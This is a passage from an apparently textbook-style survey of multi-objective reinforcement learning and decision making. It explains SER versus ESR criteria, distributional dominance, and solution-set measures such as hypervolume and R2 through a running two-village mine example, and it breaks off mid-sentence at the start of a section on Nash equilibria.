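Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, let the decision maker choose how strictly to apply the test. Roijers is among the authors. They compare vectors by

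$$\lambda\,\sigma(\mathbf{V}) + (1-\lambda)\,L(\mathbf{V}),$$

where σ(**V**) is the sorted vector and λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 this is ordinary Lorenz dominance. At λ = 1 it compares the sorted vectors directly, so it requires only that the objectives be interchangeable. If B yielded (5,5), its mixed vector would be (5, 10 − 5λ) against (1, 9 − λ) for A, and B would dominate A only for λ up to 0.25. Michailidis and colleagues prove that the set of surviving policies can only grow as λ rises and always stays within the Pareto front. They trained neural networks to find these sets for the planning of transport networks in Xi'an and Amsterdam, where the objectives are the benefits to different groups of residents. Their method did better than common multi-objective methods, particularly when there were many groups.

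They consider only deterministic policies. If the mine's owner accepts coin tosses, the fair toss between A and C has running totals of (4.5, 9) and Lorenz-dominates every other policy, so it is the only policy in the solution set. However, the villages' shares are then equal only on average.

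## Whether to average outcomes before or after scalarising

The fair coin toss between A and C looks even to the mine's owner because the owner averages the possible seasons and then scores the average. The owner could instead score each possible season and then average the scores.

Let **Z**<sup>π</sup> be the *outcome vector* of policy π, the list of totals from one run, which varies by chance. Its average is the value vector **V**<sup>π</sup>. The two criteria are

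$$\text{SER: } f\left(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{Z}^{\pi}]\right) = f(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}), \qquad \text{ESR: } \mathbb{E}\left[f(\mathbf{Z}^{\pi})\right].$$

Under *scalarised expected returns* (SER), the decision maker averages the outcome vectors and then applies the scalarisation function. Under *expected scalarised returns* (ESR), the decision maker applies the function to each outcome vector and then averages the results. According to Hayes and colleagues, SER is more common in multi-objective planning and learning, and ESR is more common in game theory.

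Suppose each policy in the mine yields exactly the amounts in the table every season, and the owner scores a result by the smaller of the two amounts:

| Policy | Average outcome | SER score | ESR score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8,1) | 1 | 1 |
| B | (4,4) | 4 | 4 |
| C | (1,8) | 1 | 1 |
| Fair toss between A and C | (4.5,4.5) | 4.5 | 1 |

The toss comes first under SER. Under ESR it scores only 1, because the smaller amount is 1 whichever way the coin lands, so B is best. An owner who multiplies the amounts also prefers the toss under SER, but under ESR scores it 8 and B 16. The order makes no difference for a weighted sum. ESR can also score the toss higher than SER does. An owner who scores by the larger amount gives it 4.5 under SER and 8 under ESR.

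### When each criterion fits

Someone who drives to work every day may care about average travel time and fuel cost over several months, which fits SER. A patient usually receives a treatment once, which fits ESR. Mertens and colleagues describe SER as assuming enough time for the average to materialise.

In the mine, that can take a long time. Suppose the company tosses the coin afresh each season and judges the plan by the smaller of its two average amounts over all the seasons so far. The expected score is 1 after one season, 2.75 after two and about 3.6 after ten. It first exceeds B's score of 4 after 32 seasons. (Alternating between A and C would reach 4.5 after two seasons, without a coin.)

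Roijers and colleagues add that repetition justifies SER only if the results accumulate for the same user. A hospital may apply one treatment policy to thousands of patients, but if the policy gives one patient full relief with severe side effects and the next patient neither, it looks good only in the hospital's averages. The case of a commuter who loses pay for each late arrival is also closer to ESR, even though the commuter makes the same journey hundreds of times.

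### How the front can leave out the best policy

As before, an analyst who allows coin tosses and draws the front from average yields will drop B and keep A, C and their mixtures. An owner who scores each season by the smaller amount would value each of these at 1 and B at 4. Offering more policies from this front doesn't help, because it is based on average yields and the owner scores each season separately.

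Ruling out coin tosses doesn't solve the problem, because a policy that involves no coin toss can still have random outcomes. Suppose that under a fifth policy, E, the company sinks a shaft into unsurveyed ground that is equally likely to yield (7.5,1) or (1,7.5). The average outcome of E is (4.25,4.25), which dominates B.

*Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Röpke, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) compares two medical treatments, scored on effectiveness and comfort. The first is equally likely to be fully effective with no comfort, (1,0), or comfortable with no effect, (0,1). The second gives (0.45,0.45) for certain. The first has the better averages, (0.5,0.5), but a patient whose utility is the product of the two scores gets 0 from either of its outcomes and about 0.2 from the second treatment.

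In the taxonomy for average values, choosing between complete policies at random can help the decision maker. It never does under ESR, because a mixture's ESR score is the average of its component policies' scores, so it can't be higher than the best of them.

### Why a policy may have to remember past rewards

ESR often makes memory valuable instead. Recall the case from Roijers and colleagues in which a decision maker arrives with earlier rewards of (5,0) or (3,3), and the last action adds either (4,4) or (0,5). The smaller total counts. If the two histories are equally likely, the possible rules score as follows:

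| Rule for the last action | SER score | ESR score |
|---|---|---|
| Always (4,4) | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Always (0,5) | 4 | 4 |
| Fair toss, whatever the history | 6 | 4.75 |
| (0,5) after (5,0), and (4,4) after (3,3) | 6 | 6 |

Under ESR, only the rule that uses the history reaches 6. Under SER, the fair toss does as well as that rule, because the average totals depend only on how often the decision maker takes each action, not on the history before it. Memory helps an SER decision maker here only if coin tosses are ruled out.

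If the function is known, a planner who adds the running total **z** to the state, as described earlier, can turn the ESR problem back into an ordinary one by paying each step according to how much it raises the score:

$$f(\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{r}) - f(\mathbf{z}).$$

After (3,3), the score is 3. The action that adds (4,4) raises it to 7, for a reward of 4, while the action that adds (0,5) leaves it unchanged, for a reward of 0. After (5,0), the same two actions give rewards of 4 and 5. The rewards add up to the final score, so maximising their expected sum maximises the ESR score. Cai, Zhang and colleagues, in *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove this equivalence, with a correction for discounting, and use it to train policies with standard learning algorithms.

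The same conversion doesn't work for SER. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) explains that an action's contribution to an SER score depends on the average outcome of the whole policy, so a planner can't judge actions one at a time.

### Comparing whole distributions

If the function is unknown, the analyst needs a solution set for ESR. In 2021, Hayes and colleagues still listed finding one as an open problem. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) proposed the first such set, and Röpke and colleagues developed the idea further. Both approaches compare policies by their *distributions*, meaning all possible outcomes and their probabilities.

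For any vector of thresholds **v**, let F<sub>π</sub>(**v**) be the chance that policy π ends up at or below the threshold on every objective at once. In the version that Röpke and colleagues use, π *first-order stochastically dominates* π′ if

$$F_{\pi}(\mathbf{v}) \le F_{\pi'}(\mathbf{v}) \quad \text{for every } \mathbf{v}.$$

They say that π *distributionally dominates* π′ if π also has a strictly better distribution on at least one objective taken alone. B dominates D in this sense. E does not dominate B, because E has a 50% chance of ending up at or below (1,8) on both objectives and B has no chance of doing so. B doesn't dominate E either, because B always ends up at or below (4,4) and E never does.

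The *distributional undominated set* contains every policy that no other available policy distributionally dominates. The *convex distributional undominated set* contains only those that no mixture of policies dominates either. For the mine with policies A to E, and no coin tosses by the company, the sets are as follows:

| Set | Policies |
|---|---|
| Best for some weighted sum | A, C |
| Pareto front of average outcomes | A, C, E |
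| Distributional undominated set | A, B, C, E |
| Convex distributional undominated set | A, B, C |

E drops out of the convex set because a fair coin toss between A and C yields (8,1) or (1,8), which improves on both of E's possible outcomes. The company can do better than E without the toss. For any strictly increasing function, the average of A's and C's scores is higher than E's score, so at least one of them scores higher than E.

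Röpke and colleagues prove that distributional dominance implies Pareto dominance of the averages, so the distributional undominated set always contains the Pareto front. The convex set always contains the policies that are best for weighted sums. B and E show that neither the convex set nor the Pareto front has to contain the other.

### Which decision makers the theorems cover

Röpke and colleagues first prove that a policy with higher expected utility than another for every strictly increasing function must distributionally dominate it. To discard policies safely, an analyst needs the converse, and they prove this only for two objectives and for functions that also satisfy

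$$\frac{\partial^2 f(x_1, x_2)}{\partial x_1\, \partial x_2} \le 0.$$

This condition is one form of *multivariate risk aversion*. It means that an extra tonne of one mineral is never worth more because the owner has more of the other. Offered a fair gamble between (8,1) and (1,8) and another between (8,8) and (1,1), the owner never prefers the second, which includes the worst outcome. For these decision makers, the distributional undominated set contains every optimal policy, and the convex set contains at least one.

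An owner who adds the square roots of the two amounts meets the condition. This owner scores B at 4, and scores the toss between A and C at 4.24 under SER but 3.83 under ESR. Under ESR the owner therefore prefers B to the toss, so the Pareto front can omit the best option for someone the theorems cover.

However, the theorems don't cover the patient who multiplies effectiveness by comfort, although Röpke and colleagues use that patient to motivate their sets. The theorems don't apply because multiplication makes an extra unit of one good worth more when there is more of the other. The gamble between (8,8) and (1,1) has an average utility of 32.5, while the one between (8,1) and (1,8) averages 8. The theorems also don't cover a utility function that takes the smaller of the two amounts, for a similar reason.

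For such functions, the distributional undominated set can omit the best policy. Consider these two policies, adapted from a counterexample in the paper's appendix:

- The first yields (2.1,4) with probability 2/3 and (4,2) with probability 1/3.
- The second yields (2,2), (2,4) or (4,4), each with probability 1/3.

The first policy distributionally dominates the second, so the set excludes the second. But an owner whose utility is the product of the amounts averages about 9.3 from the second policy and 8.3 from the first. An owner whose utility is the smaller amount also does better with the second, averaging about 2.7 rather than 2.1.

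Röpke revisited this definition in the 2026 dissertation after learning that the standard form of stochastic dominance for vectors is stricter. The standard form uses *upper sets*. If an upper set contains an outcome, it also contains every outcome at least as good. For each upper set, a dominating policy must be at least as likely as its rival to produce an outcome in that set. The first policy above fails this test because it never yields four or more of both minerals, while the second does a third of the time.

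Cai and colleagues had already used the stricter form, in which one distribution dominates another if its expected utility is at least as high for every function that never falls when an objective improves. They prove that the undominated set contains every policy that is optimal for some strictly increasing function. This result doesn't need the condition on risk aversion or the limit to two objectives, and it is the closer ESR counterpart of the earlier result about strictly increasing functions and averages. The undominated set also contains the Pareto front.

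Röpke nevertheless kept the 2023 definition because it is much easier to compute, discards more policies, and appears sufficient for multivariate risk-averse decision makers. These are good reasons if the decision maker is known to be multivariate risk-averse. Otherwise, the extra policies it discards include some that the decision maker might want. Röpke leaves open whether the theorems extend beyond two objectives.

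### How large the sets become

To find the distributional undominated set, Röpke and colleagues adapted Pareto Q-learning so that it keeps sets of outcome distributions instead of sets of average vectors. They tested the method on randomly generated problems with two objectives, five at each of three sizes. The small problems had 5 states, 2 actions and 3 time steps, and the large ones had 15 states, 4 actions and 7 time steps. The last three columns give the average share of the distributional undominated set that each smaller set kept:

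| Problem size | Policies in the distributional undominated set | Convex version | Pareto front | Best for weighted sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 13 | 96% | 40% | 36% |
| Medium | 372 | 61% | 6% | 3% |
| Large | 639 | 53% | 3% | 1% |

Even the convex version leaves hundreds of policies for a large problem, far more than a council or a patient could compare by hand. The average computation time also rose from 81 seconds for the small problems to 17 hours for the large ones. The set sizes are only rough estimates, because the method rounded the distributions and merged similar ones to keep the sets manageable. Random problems also lack the structure of most real ones.

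The convex set contained the whole Pareto front in every experiment, although the theory doesn't guarantee this.

The team then measured how much two ESR decision makers would gain from the larger distributional set in one sample problem. The first multiplies the two objectives. This decision maker's highest expected utility was 34.87 on the Pareto front and 49.59 in the distributional set, a gain of 42%. The second takes the smaller of the two objectives, and the highest expected utility rose from 5.37 to 6.49, a gain of 21%. In both cases the better policy had a Pareto-dominated average. Neither utility function meets the condition in the theorems, so the set may have left out still better policies.

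### Problems that need more than one order

A decision maker may have reasons to score results at several levels at once. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a small company that assigns three workers to three tasks involving toxic substances, with each worker's exposure as a separate objective. A high dose can do harm within a day, a moderate one over a month, and a low one over years. Scoring each day, each month or the long-run average would each address one of these harms, but a responsible employer has to consider all three.

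In their numerical version, harm rises most steeply at a dose of about 25 in a day and 400 in a month. The most skilled worker receives an average dose of 17.5 a day on the most toxic task, which is below the daily level but adds up to 525 over 30 days. Giving some of those days to the next most skilled worker lowers the first worker's monthly total but exposes the second to 28 a day. Mertens and colleagues find that each criterion leads to a different policy, and that combining them leads to another.

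Kim and colleagues propose a formula that applies one function before averaging and another after it:

$$G\left(\mathbb{E}[F(\mathbf{Z}^{\pi})]\right).$$

Here F can turn each outcome into several scores, and G combines their averages. Suppose each village values a season's haul at its square root, and the owner wants to maximise the lower of the two villages' average scores. B gives both villages a score of 2. The fair toss between A and C gives each an average of 1.91, and A alone leaves one of them at 1. Unlike an owner who applies the smaller-amount rule to each season, this owner sees some fairness in giving both villages the same chance. SER and ESR are special cases in which F or G only passes on or adds up its inputs.

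### What the vectors have to measure

The utility-based approach can handle the difference between SER and ESR by making the criterion part of the problem. For ESR, the analyst replaces f(**V**<sup>π</sup>) with 𝔼[f(**Z**<sup>π</sup>)] in the definition of the undominated set and derives the set again. But supporters of the approach were slow to do this. Roijers and colleagues based their 2013 taxonomy on SER and discussed ESR only under future work, where they said they knew of no research on multi-objective Markov decision processes that used it. Deriving a solution set from assumptions about the user is reliable only if the analyst has also asked how the user feels about uncertain outcomes.

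Anyone using the axiomatic approach must answer the same question before identifying the Pareto front. Suppose the vectors are average yields. The owner who scores each season by the smaller amount then violates Noghin's Pareto axiom by choosing B over the toss that dominates it, although this owner never objects to getting more of either mineral. The axiom is plausible for the amounts people actually receive, but it holds for average amounts only if people judge by averages.

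A supporter of the axiomatic approach could respond by changing the objectives so that, for each pair of thresholds, the chance of exceeding at least one of them is a separate objective. First-order stochastic dominance, as Röpke and colleagues define it, is then ordinary Pareto dominance over infinitely many objectives. This keeps the form of the approach, but the axiom can't determine whether to use two averages or infinitely many probabilities. That depends on whether the user cares about individual outcomes. A reservoir policy that wets a few fields every year can have the same average flood damage as one that destroys a village once in fifty years, and the analyst has to ask the people downstream whether they regard the two as equal.

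## Judging and shortening a solution set

An exact solution set can contain hundreds of policies, too many to read, and a learning algorithm may never find them all. The decision maker then sees only part of the set, and someone has to judge how good that part is. Suppose one analyst offers the mining company policies A and B, and another offers A and C. The company judges policies by their average yields and rules out coin tosses.

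Pareto dominance doesn't settle whether {A, B} or {A, C} is better. In *Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers*, Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues (2002) call one set better than another if the two differ and, for every policy in the second, the first contains one that is at least as good on every objective. By this test, {A, B, C} is better than either pair, but neither pair is better than the other, because {A, B} has no policy to match C and {A, C} has none to match B.

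Researchers usually want a number so that they can say how much better one algorithm's result is. But Zitzler and colleagues proved that no finite list of scores, each calculated from one set alone, can determine exactly when one set is better than another. An exact test would have to give every two different sets different lists of scores, but there are more possible sets than finite lists of real numbers. A scoring method therefore either misses some improvements or ranks some pairs that dominance leaves unranked.

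### Hypervolume

The *hypervolume* of a set is the size of the region that its policies dominate, measured from a reference point. With two objectives, it is an area. If the reference point is (0,0), A covers an 8-by-1 rectangle and B covers a 4-by-4 square, and they overlap in a 4-by-1 strip. The hypervolume of {A, B} is therefore 8 + 16 − 4 = 20. For {A, C} it is 8 + 8 − 1 = 15, and for all three policies it is 24.

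Hypervolume rises whenever a set becomes better in the sense defined above, as long as every policy lies above the reference point on every objective. In 2002, Zitzler and colleagues knew of no other score for a single set with this property. Tu, Kantas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Multi-objective optimisation via the R2 utilities* that, if the front is finite, the smallest set with the highest possible score is therefore the front itself. This makes hypervolume a natural measure for the axiomatic approach. It also keeps some of the front's independence from units, since recording one mineral in hundreds of tonnes rather than thousands multiplies every hypervolume by ten and does not change the ranking.

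The reference point is harder to defend. If the analyst moves it from (0,0) to (−2,−2), {A, B} scores 48 and {A, C} scores 51, so the ranking reverses although no yield has changed. This happens because moving the point away adds long strips to the areas of the extreme policies. If the analyst instead sets it at the lowest yields on the front, (1,1), then A and C cover no area, so {A, B} scores 9 and {A, C} scores 0. Röpke and colleagues set the reference point this way in their tests of the front-finding method IPRO, and warned that this choice can distort the results.

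### Expected utility and maximum utility loss

On the utility-based view, a solution set is worth the utility a user can get by choosing from it. Zintgraf, Kanters and colleagues (2015) applied this idea to evaluating multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) in *Quality Assessment of MORL Algorithms*. They argued that most comparisons relied on a few limited benchmarks and on measures that did not directly express utility, and that algorithms that return approximate sets should be compared on user utility across a wide range of problems. They proposed a more general benchmark and two measures.

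The *expected utility* of a set S is the average score of the user's best choice from it, over a probability distribution p on the admissible family:

$$\mathrm{EU}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim p}\left[\max_{\pi \in S} f(\mathbf{V}^{\pi})\right].$$

The *maximum utility loss* is the most that any user in the family could lose by choosing from S instead of from all the allowed policies:

$$\mathrm{MUL}(S) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}}\left[\max_{\pi \in \Pi} f(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}) - \max_{\pi \in S} f(\mathbf{V}^{\pi})\right].$$

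Suppose the company will use a weighted sum, and every weight w from 0 to 1 on the first mineral is equally likely. A scores 1 + 7w and B scores 4, so a company with only A and B takes B when w is below 3/7 and A otherwise. Its average score is 36/7, or about 5.14. With A and C instead, the average is 6.25. The loss from having only A and B is greatest when only the second mineral counts, because B scores 4 and C would score 8.

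| Set | Hypervolume from (0,0) | Expected utility | Maximum utility loss | Score if the smaller amount counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 20 | 5.14 | 4 | 4 |
| A, C | 15 | 6.25 | 0 | 1 |
| A, B, C | 24 | 6.25 | 0 | 4 |

Hypervolume ranks {A, B} above {A, C}, but both utility-based measures rank {A, C} higher. Adding B to {A, C} raises the hypervolume by 9 but does not increase utility for a user whose utility function is a weighted sum. Each measure gives its best score to the solution set of its own approach. The smallest set with the highest hypervolume is the Pareto front, and the smallest set with the highest expected utility in this example is the convex coverage set. A researcher who picks one of these measures to compare algorithms is therefore taking a position on which solution set the algorithms should search for.

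B matters again in the last column, because an owner who maximises the smaller amount gets 1 from {A, C} but 4 from a list that includes B. If the analyst thinks there is more than about a 27% chance that the company has this utility function instead of a weighted sum, {A, B} has a higher expected utility than {A, C}.

That threshold also depends on how the scores are scaled. If the analyst records the smaller amount in hundreds of tonnes, the owner's decisions stay the same, but the gap between 1 and 4 becomes one between 10 and 40, and the threshold drops below 4%. Averaging over different functions only makes sense if their scores are on a common scale, so Röpke and colleagues rescaled every function to run from 0 to 1 over the range of possible outcomes.

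### Hansen and Jaszkiewicz's measure

In a 1998 technical report, *Evaluating the quality of approximations to the non-dominated set*, the optimisation researchers Michael Hansen and Andrzej Jaszkiewicz had already used distributions over utility functions to judge solution sets. According to Zitzler and colleagues, Hansen and Jaszkiewicz designed their measures to include information about preferences, and suggested weighted Tchebycheff functions when none was available.

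The best known of these measures is *R2*, which Tu and colleagues describe as the expected utility of a reference set minus that of the set being tested. The usual version treats all weights as equally likely and uses Tchebycheff functions, because they can reach the whole front.

In the mine, with a target of (8,8) and without the small extra term, the score is minus the largest weighted shortfall. The average shortfall is 2.27 for {A, B}, 1.75 for {A, C} and 1.55 for all three policies. {A, C} is still the better pair, but adding B now lowers the average because B is the best policy for any w between 4/11 and 7/11.

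Analysts often replace the continuous range of weights with a finite list. If the list contains only 0 and 1, C and A are the best policies and B adds nothing. *R2 v2* (2024) notes that a list of n weights can reward at most n policies, so a set may improve without any change in its score. The paper presents a version of the score for two objectives that avoids this problem.

*Quantitative comparison of approximate solution sets for Bi-criteria optimization problems* developed a similar measure, the Integrated Preference Functional, for which the decision maker supplies the distribution of weights.

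### The users implied by hypervolume

Tu and colleagues use the name *R2 utility* for any score that averages a user's best result over a distribution of scalarisation functions. Expected utility as Zintgraf and colleagues define it has this form, and so does hypervolume. For two objectives and a reference point of (0,0), the identity is

$$\mathrm{HV}(S) = \frac{\pi}{4}\; \mathbb{E}_{\lambda}\left[\max_{\mathbf{V} \in S}\; \min\left(\frac{V_1}{\lambda_1}, \frac{V_2}{\lambda_2}\right)^{2}\right],$$

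where π is the number 3.14…, not a policy, and (λ₁, λ₂) is a direction drawn evenly from the quarter circle between the two axes. The identity comes from calculating the area in thin wedges around the reference point instead of in rectangles.

The function inside the brackets is the utility of a user such as an alloy maker who needs the two minerals in the fixed proportion λ₁ to λ₂. The smaller of the two ratios is the number of batches the haul allows, and the alloy maker values the haul at the square of that number. B is the best policy for any alloy maker whose proportion lies between 4 to 1 and 1 to 4, which covers about 69% of the directions, but it is never the best for sellers at market prices. The reversal on the mine occurs because hypervolume and expected utility apply the same calculation to different users.

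The identity is only algebra, so using hypervolume doesn't commit anyone to a belief about alloy makers. But the ranking is the same whether or not anyone holds that belief, and a company that sells at market prices would be poorly served by an analyst who chose {A, B} for its larger hypervolume.

### Is the distribution just another assumption?

Tu and colleagues say that the standard R2 uses an even distribution mostly for convenience. They also say there is no clear-cut way to choose the utility functions and their probabilities, because the choice depends on preferences that may be hard to elicit.

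How much the assumption matters depends on which policies the set leaves out. {A, C} contains a best policy for every weight, so no distribution of weights can give another set a higher expected utility. The distribution matters when choosing between {A, B} and {B, C}. They tie if all weights are equally likely, but if the weight on the first mineral is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1, {A, B} scores 6.25 and {B, C} scores 4.04.

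Maximum utility loss requires a family of utility functions but no distribution over them. However, it depends entirely on the user who fares worst, however unlikely that user is. If the company will look at only one policy, B is the best choice by this measure, with a loss of 4 against 7 for A or C. By expected utility with even weights, A and C are better, at 4.5 against 4 for B.

Calculating the loss also requires the best policy for each function, which researchers rarely know for a large problem. Röpke and colleagues used the best policies that any of the tested algorithms had found, so their figures don't account for any better policy that every algorithm missed. They drew their utility functions at random from a family of increasing, piecewise linear functions, and noted that their sampling method favoured risk-averse users.

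Their results show that the choice of measure can change which algorithm looks best. One of their test problems was Minecart, in which an agent collects two ores while trying to save fuel. IPRO's hypervolume was comparable to its rivals', and two of its three versions had a lower maximum utility loss than any rival. But Röpke and colleagues also measured the distance from each algorithm's set to the policy on the Pareto front that was farthest from it. On this measure, two methods designed for weighted sums did best, at 0.42, while the same two versions of IPRO scored 0.54 and 0.66.

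Zitzler and colleagues recommended in 2002 that researchers state the assumptions behind their measures for each problem, because the measures often include information about preferences. The recommendation applies equally to the reference point for hypervolume and the distribution for expected utility.

### Building a short list one policy at a time

An analyst who has found a large set of policies but wants to show only a few can use the same measures to choose them. A simple way is to start with the policy that scores highest alone and keep adding whichever policy raises the score most. For weighted sums with all weights equally likely, A and C tie for the highest score at 4.5. If the analyst starts with A, adding C raises the score by 1.75 and adding B by only 0.64, so the short list is {A, C}. With hypervolume measured from (0,0), the analyst starts with B and then adds A or C.

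Tu and colleagues show that this works reasonably well for every R2 utility, because the gain from adding a policy never grows as the list gets longer. For example, C adds 1.75 to {A} but only 1.11 to {A, B}. If scores can't be negative, an older theorem about such functions guarantees that the method reaches at least 63% of the best possible score for a list of the same length. With a list twice as long, the method reaches at least 86% of the best score for the original length. Finding the best list exactly is *NP-hard* in general, which means no known algorithm can solve all large cases in a reasonable time.

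### Axioms for shortening a Pareto front

An analyst who doesn't want to assume utility functions can instead look for a short list that represents the front. Boehmer and Wittmann (2025), in *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization*, compare three ways to do this. All three use the distance between two policies, which is the sum of their differences on each objective. A and B are 4 + 3 = 7 apart, B and C are also 7 apart, and A and C are 14 apart.

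- *Uniformity* is the smallest distance between any two policies on the list. A higher figure is better, because it means the list has no near-duplicates.
- *Coverage* is the largest distance from any policy on the front to the nearest one on the list, so a lower figure is better. (Despite the name, it has nothing to do with coverage sets.)
- *Directed coverage*, which Boehmer and Wittmann introduced, is the same except that it counts only the objectives on which the omitted policy is better.

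A choice between (1,0) and (0,ε), where ε is very small, illustrates the motivation for directed coverage. If there is room for only one point, ordinary coverage treats them as equally good, because the distance between them is the same whichever is kept. But omitting (1,0) loses a whole unit of the first objective, while omitting (0,ε) loses only ε of the second.

For a list of two policies from the mine, {A, C} is the best pair by uniformity. Coverage is 7 for all three pairs. {A, C} is also the best pair by directed coverage. Its score is 3, because B yields three thousand tonnes more than A of one mineral and three thousand tonnes more than C of the other. Either pair that includes B scores 4.

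Boehmer and Wittmann treat the problem as an election in which the policies are candidates and the objectives are voters, and borrow a method from voting theory. They state conditions that a good selection rule might meet, and check which rules meet them:

| Axiom | What it requires | Measures that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | A policy on the list stays there if it improves | Directed coverage |
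| Split-proofness | Replacing a policy with two almost identical ones doesn't put both on the list or otherwise change it | Uniformity |
| Extremism monotonicity | A listed policy with the highest or lowest score on an objective stays if that score becomes more extreme | Uniformity |
| Standout consistency | A policy is on the list if its smallest lead over any other exceeds the largest lead any other has over it | Directed coverage |
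| Outlier consistency | A policy is on the list if it is further from every other than any two of the others are from each other | Coverage |

They regard the first two as broadly desirable and the other three as more subjective. None of the three measures satisfies both of the first two, although the paper does not prove that no measure could.

The failure of monotonicity is easy to reproduce. Suppose the front also contains a policy F that yields (3.5,4.5), and the company wants a list of three. Uniformity selects A, B and C, which are at least 7 apart. If B then improves from (4,4) to (6,4), it is only 5 away from A, while F is at least 6 away from both A and C. B's improvement therefore causes uniformity to replace B with F.

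These axioms still rely on some assumptions about utility. The *lead* of one policy over another is the sum of its advantages on the objectives where it is ahead. If B yielded (5,5), its lead over A or C would be 4 and theirs over B would be 3, so B would be a standout. The difference between two policies' leads over each other equals the difference between their totals, so a standout always has the highest total. Standout consistency therefore guarantees a place for a policy that an equally weighted sum ranks first. Adding differences across objectives also requires a common scale, unlike finding the Pareto front.

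With two objectives, algorithms can find the best list quickly under any of the three measures. Boehmer and Wittmann prove that the problem becomes NP-hard with three objectives. If each objective only approves or rejects each policy, a fast method exists for any fixed number of objectives. If each objective only ranks the policies, the problem is NP-hard when the number of objectives has no limit, but its difficulty for a fixed number above two is still an open question.

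They also ran the three methods on 19 fronts. Thirteen came from standard artificial problems with two or three objectives, and six came from simulated agents that had learned a task with two objectives. They cut any front with more than 200 policies down to 200, then made lists containing 5%, 10% or 25% of the policies. The methods produced very different lists. For the simulated agents at 5%, the directed-coverage lists had on average only 51% of the best uniformity, and the uniformity lists had a directed-coverage figure 88% above the best.

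However, the average hypervolume of the lists never fell more than 10% below the best in any group of tests. With 25% of the policies, it was at least 95% of the best for every method. Hypervolume is therefore little help in choosing between lists that would look very different to a decision maker.

### What researchers report in 2026

Recent papers often report measures from both traditions. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) uses hypervolume and expected utility as its main measures, and notes that only hypervolume needs a reference point. MORL-Baselines, a software toolkit for the field, provides hypervolume and maximum utility loss, which it credits to Zintgraf and colleagues. In optimisation, *Exact and Fast Subset Selection Algorithms for the Bi-objective Integral R2 Indicator* (2026) uses a continuous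 form of R2 to select short lists.

A set can have a good average and still serve some users badly, so the September paper adds the share of weights that a learned policy has "abandoned" by the 90% test described earlier. It compares this share with an effective number of trade-offs, which is highest when each outcome on offer is best for an equal share of the weights. A set can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In the mine example, {A, B} has an effective number of 1.98 out of a possible 2, because A is better for 4/7 of the weights and B for 3/7. But compared with {A, C}, it abandons about 47% of the weights, and for all of these the company would have wanted C.

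The paper applies both figures to a training shortcut called relabelling, in which a learner stores an episode as if the trade-off it achieved had been the one requested. Relabelling reduced performance in 19 of 36 combinations of algorithm and test problem and improved it in one. The abandoned share correlated more strongly with the change in performance (−0.73) than the effective number did (0.40). Some of that correlation is expected, because the abandoned share and expected utility are calculated from the same outcomes. A milder form, which mixes the requested trade-off with the achieved one, cut the abandoned share from 69% to 6%.

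## Several decision makers with different scalarisation functions

So far, a single decision maker has picked from the set, even when the analyst didn't know that person's scalarisation function. Often the result affects several people who weigh the objectives differently. The analyst then needs to know who controls what. A committee chooses one policy for everybody, whereas drivers on a road each control only their own actions and can change them whenever it suits them.

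### A shared menu for a committee

Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-objective multi-agent decision making*, describe friends planning a holiday together. They agree that cost, distance to the beach, hours of sun and nearby museums all matter, but not on how much each matters. In such cases, the survey recommends starting the negotiation from a coverage set, preferably with a contract that commits everyone to a policy from the set. If the admissible family includes every friend's scalarisation function, the set will contain each friend's favourite policy.

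However, the convex coverage set may leave out the best compromise. Suppose two partners own the mine and rule out coin tosses. Both use weighted sums, one with a weight of 0.7 on the first mineral and the other with 0.3. The set contains their favourites, A and C. Each partner scores their own favourite at 5.9, the other's at 3.1 and B at 4. If they want to protect whichever of them does worse, they should choose B, but the set excludes it because no weighting ranks it first.

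The Pareto front does include B. If every member's function is strictly increasing and the committee never objects to higher scores for its members, at least one of the committee's best choices is always on the front. A supporter of the utility-based approach can get the same menu by treating the committee as the decision maker and adding its combined function to the family. A menu that covers only the members' own functions can leave out the committee's best choice.

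### Choosing from the menu

Even a complete menu doesn't settle the disagreement. The three partners discussed earlier voted their way to D, although all of them preferred B to D. If the analyst removes D, their rankings are B, C, A for the first partner, A, B, C for the second and C, A, B for the third. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the outcome.

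Other voting rules have problems too. Under the *Borda count*, each member gives their last choice 0 points, the one above it 1 point, and so on. With D included, B wins with 6 points against 5 for A, 4 for C and 3 for D. Removing D, a policy that nobody should choose, leaves A, B and C tied at 3 points each.

Adding up the members' scores brings back the problem of units. For the two partners with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, A and C both total 9 and B totals 8. If the first partner doubles all of their own scores, which changes none of their preferences, A beats C by 14.9 to 12.1. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, reject adding up for this reason and use only each member's ranking. Their version of the Borda count gives a policy points for the share of all possible policies, including randomised ones, that a member likes less, so the result doesn't depend on which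 policies the analyst lists. A committee still has to choose among such rules, since the paper also adapts the *proportional veto core*, which is based on the idea that 40% of the members should be able to veto 40% of the policies.

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers letting the people affected by an AI system vote on a learned set of Pareto-optimal policies, but warns that this would be slow and subject to the known limits of voting systems. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) also offers a portfolio of policies, but varies the function that combines people's rewards, so that decision makers can see how each group fares as the function changes.

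Members may also misstate their preferences. Rădulescu and colleagues suggest estimating everyone's weights and using the average to find a default compromise. For the two partners, the average is 0.5, at which A and C tie. The first partner can break the tie in favour of A by claiming a weight of 0.9. Economists try to design payments that encourage honesty, but the survey points out that such schemes typically require members to state their preferences exactly. Many committees want a menu because their members can't state their preferences that exactly.

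### When each party acts for itself

In a *multi-objective normal-form game*, each player chooses an action, and the combination of actions determines a vector of payoffs for each player. A player's strategy can be random. A *Nash equilibrium* is a joint strategy that no player can improve on, by their own standards, by changing only their own part. Under SER, players score their average payoffs, so the condition is

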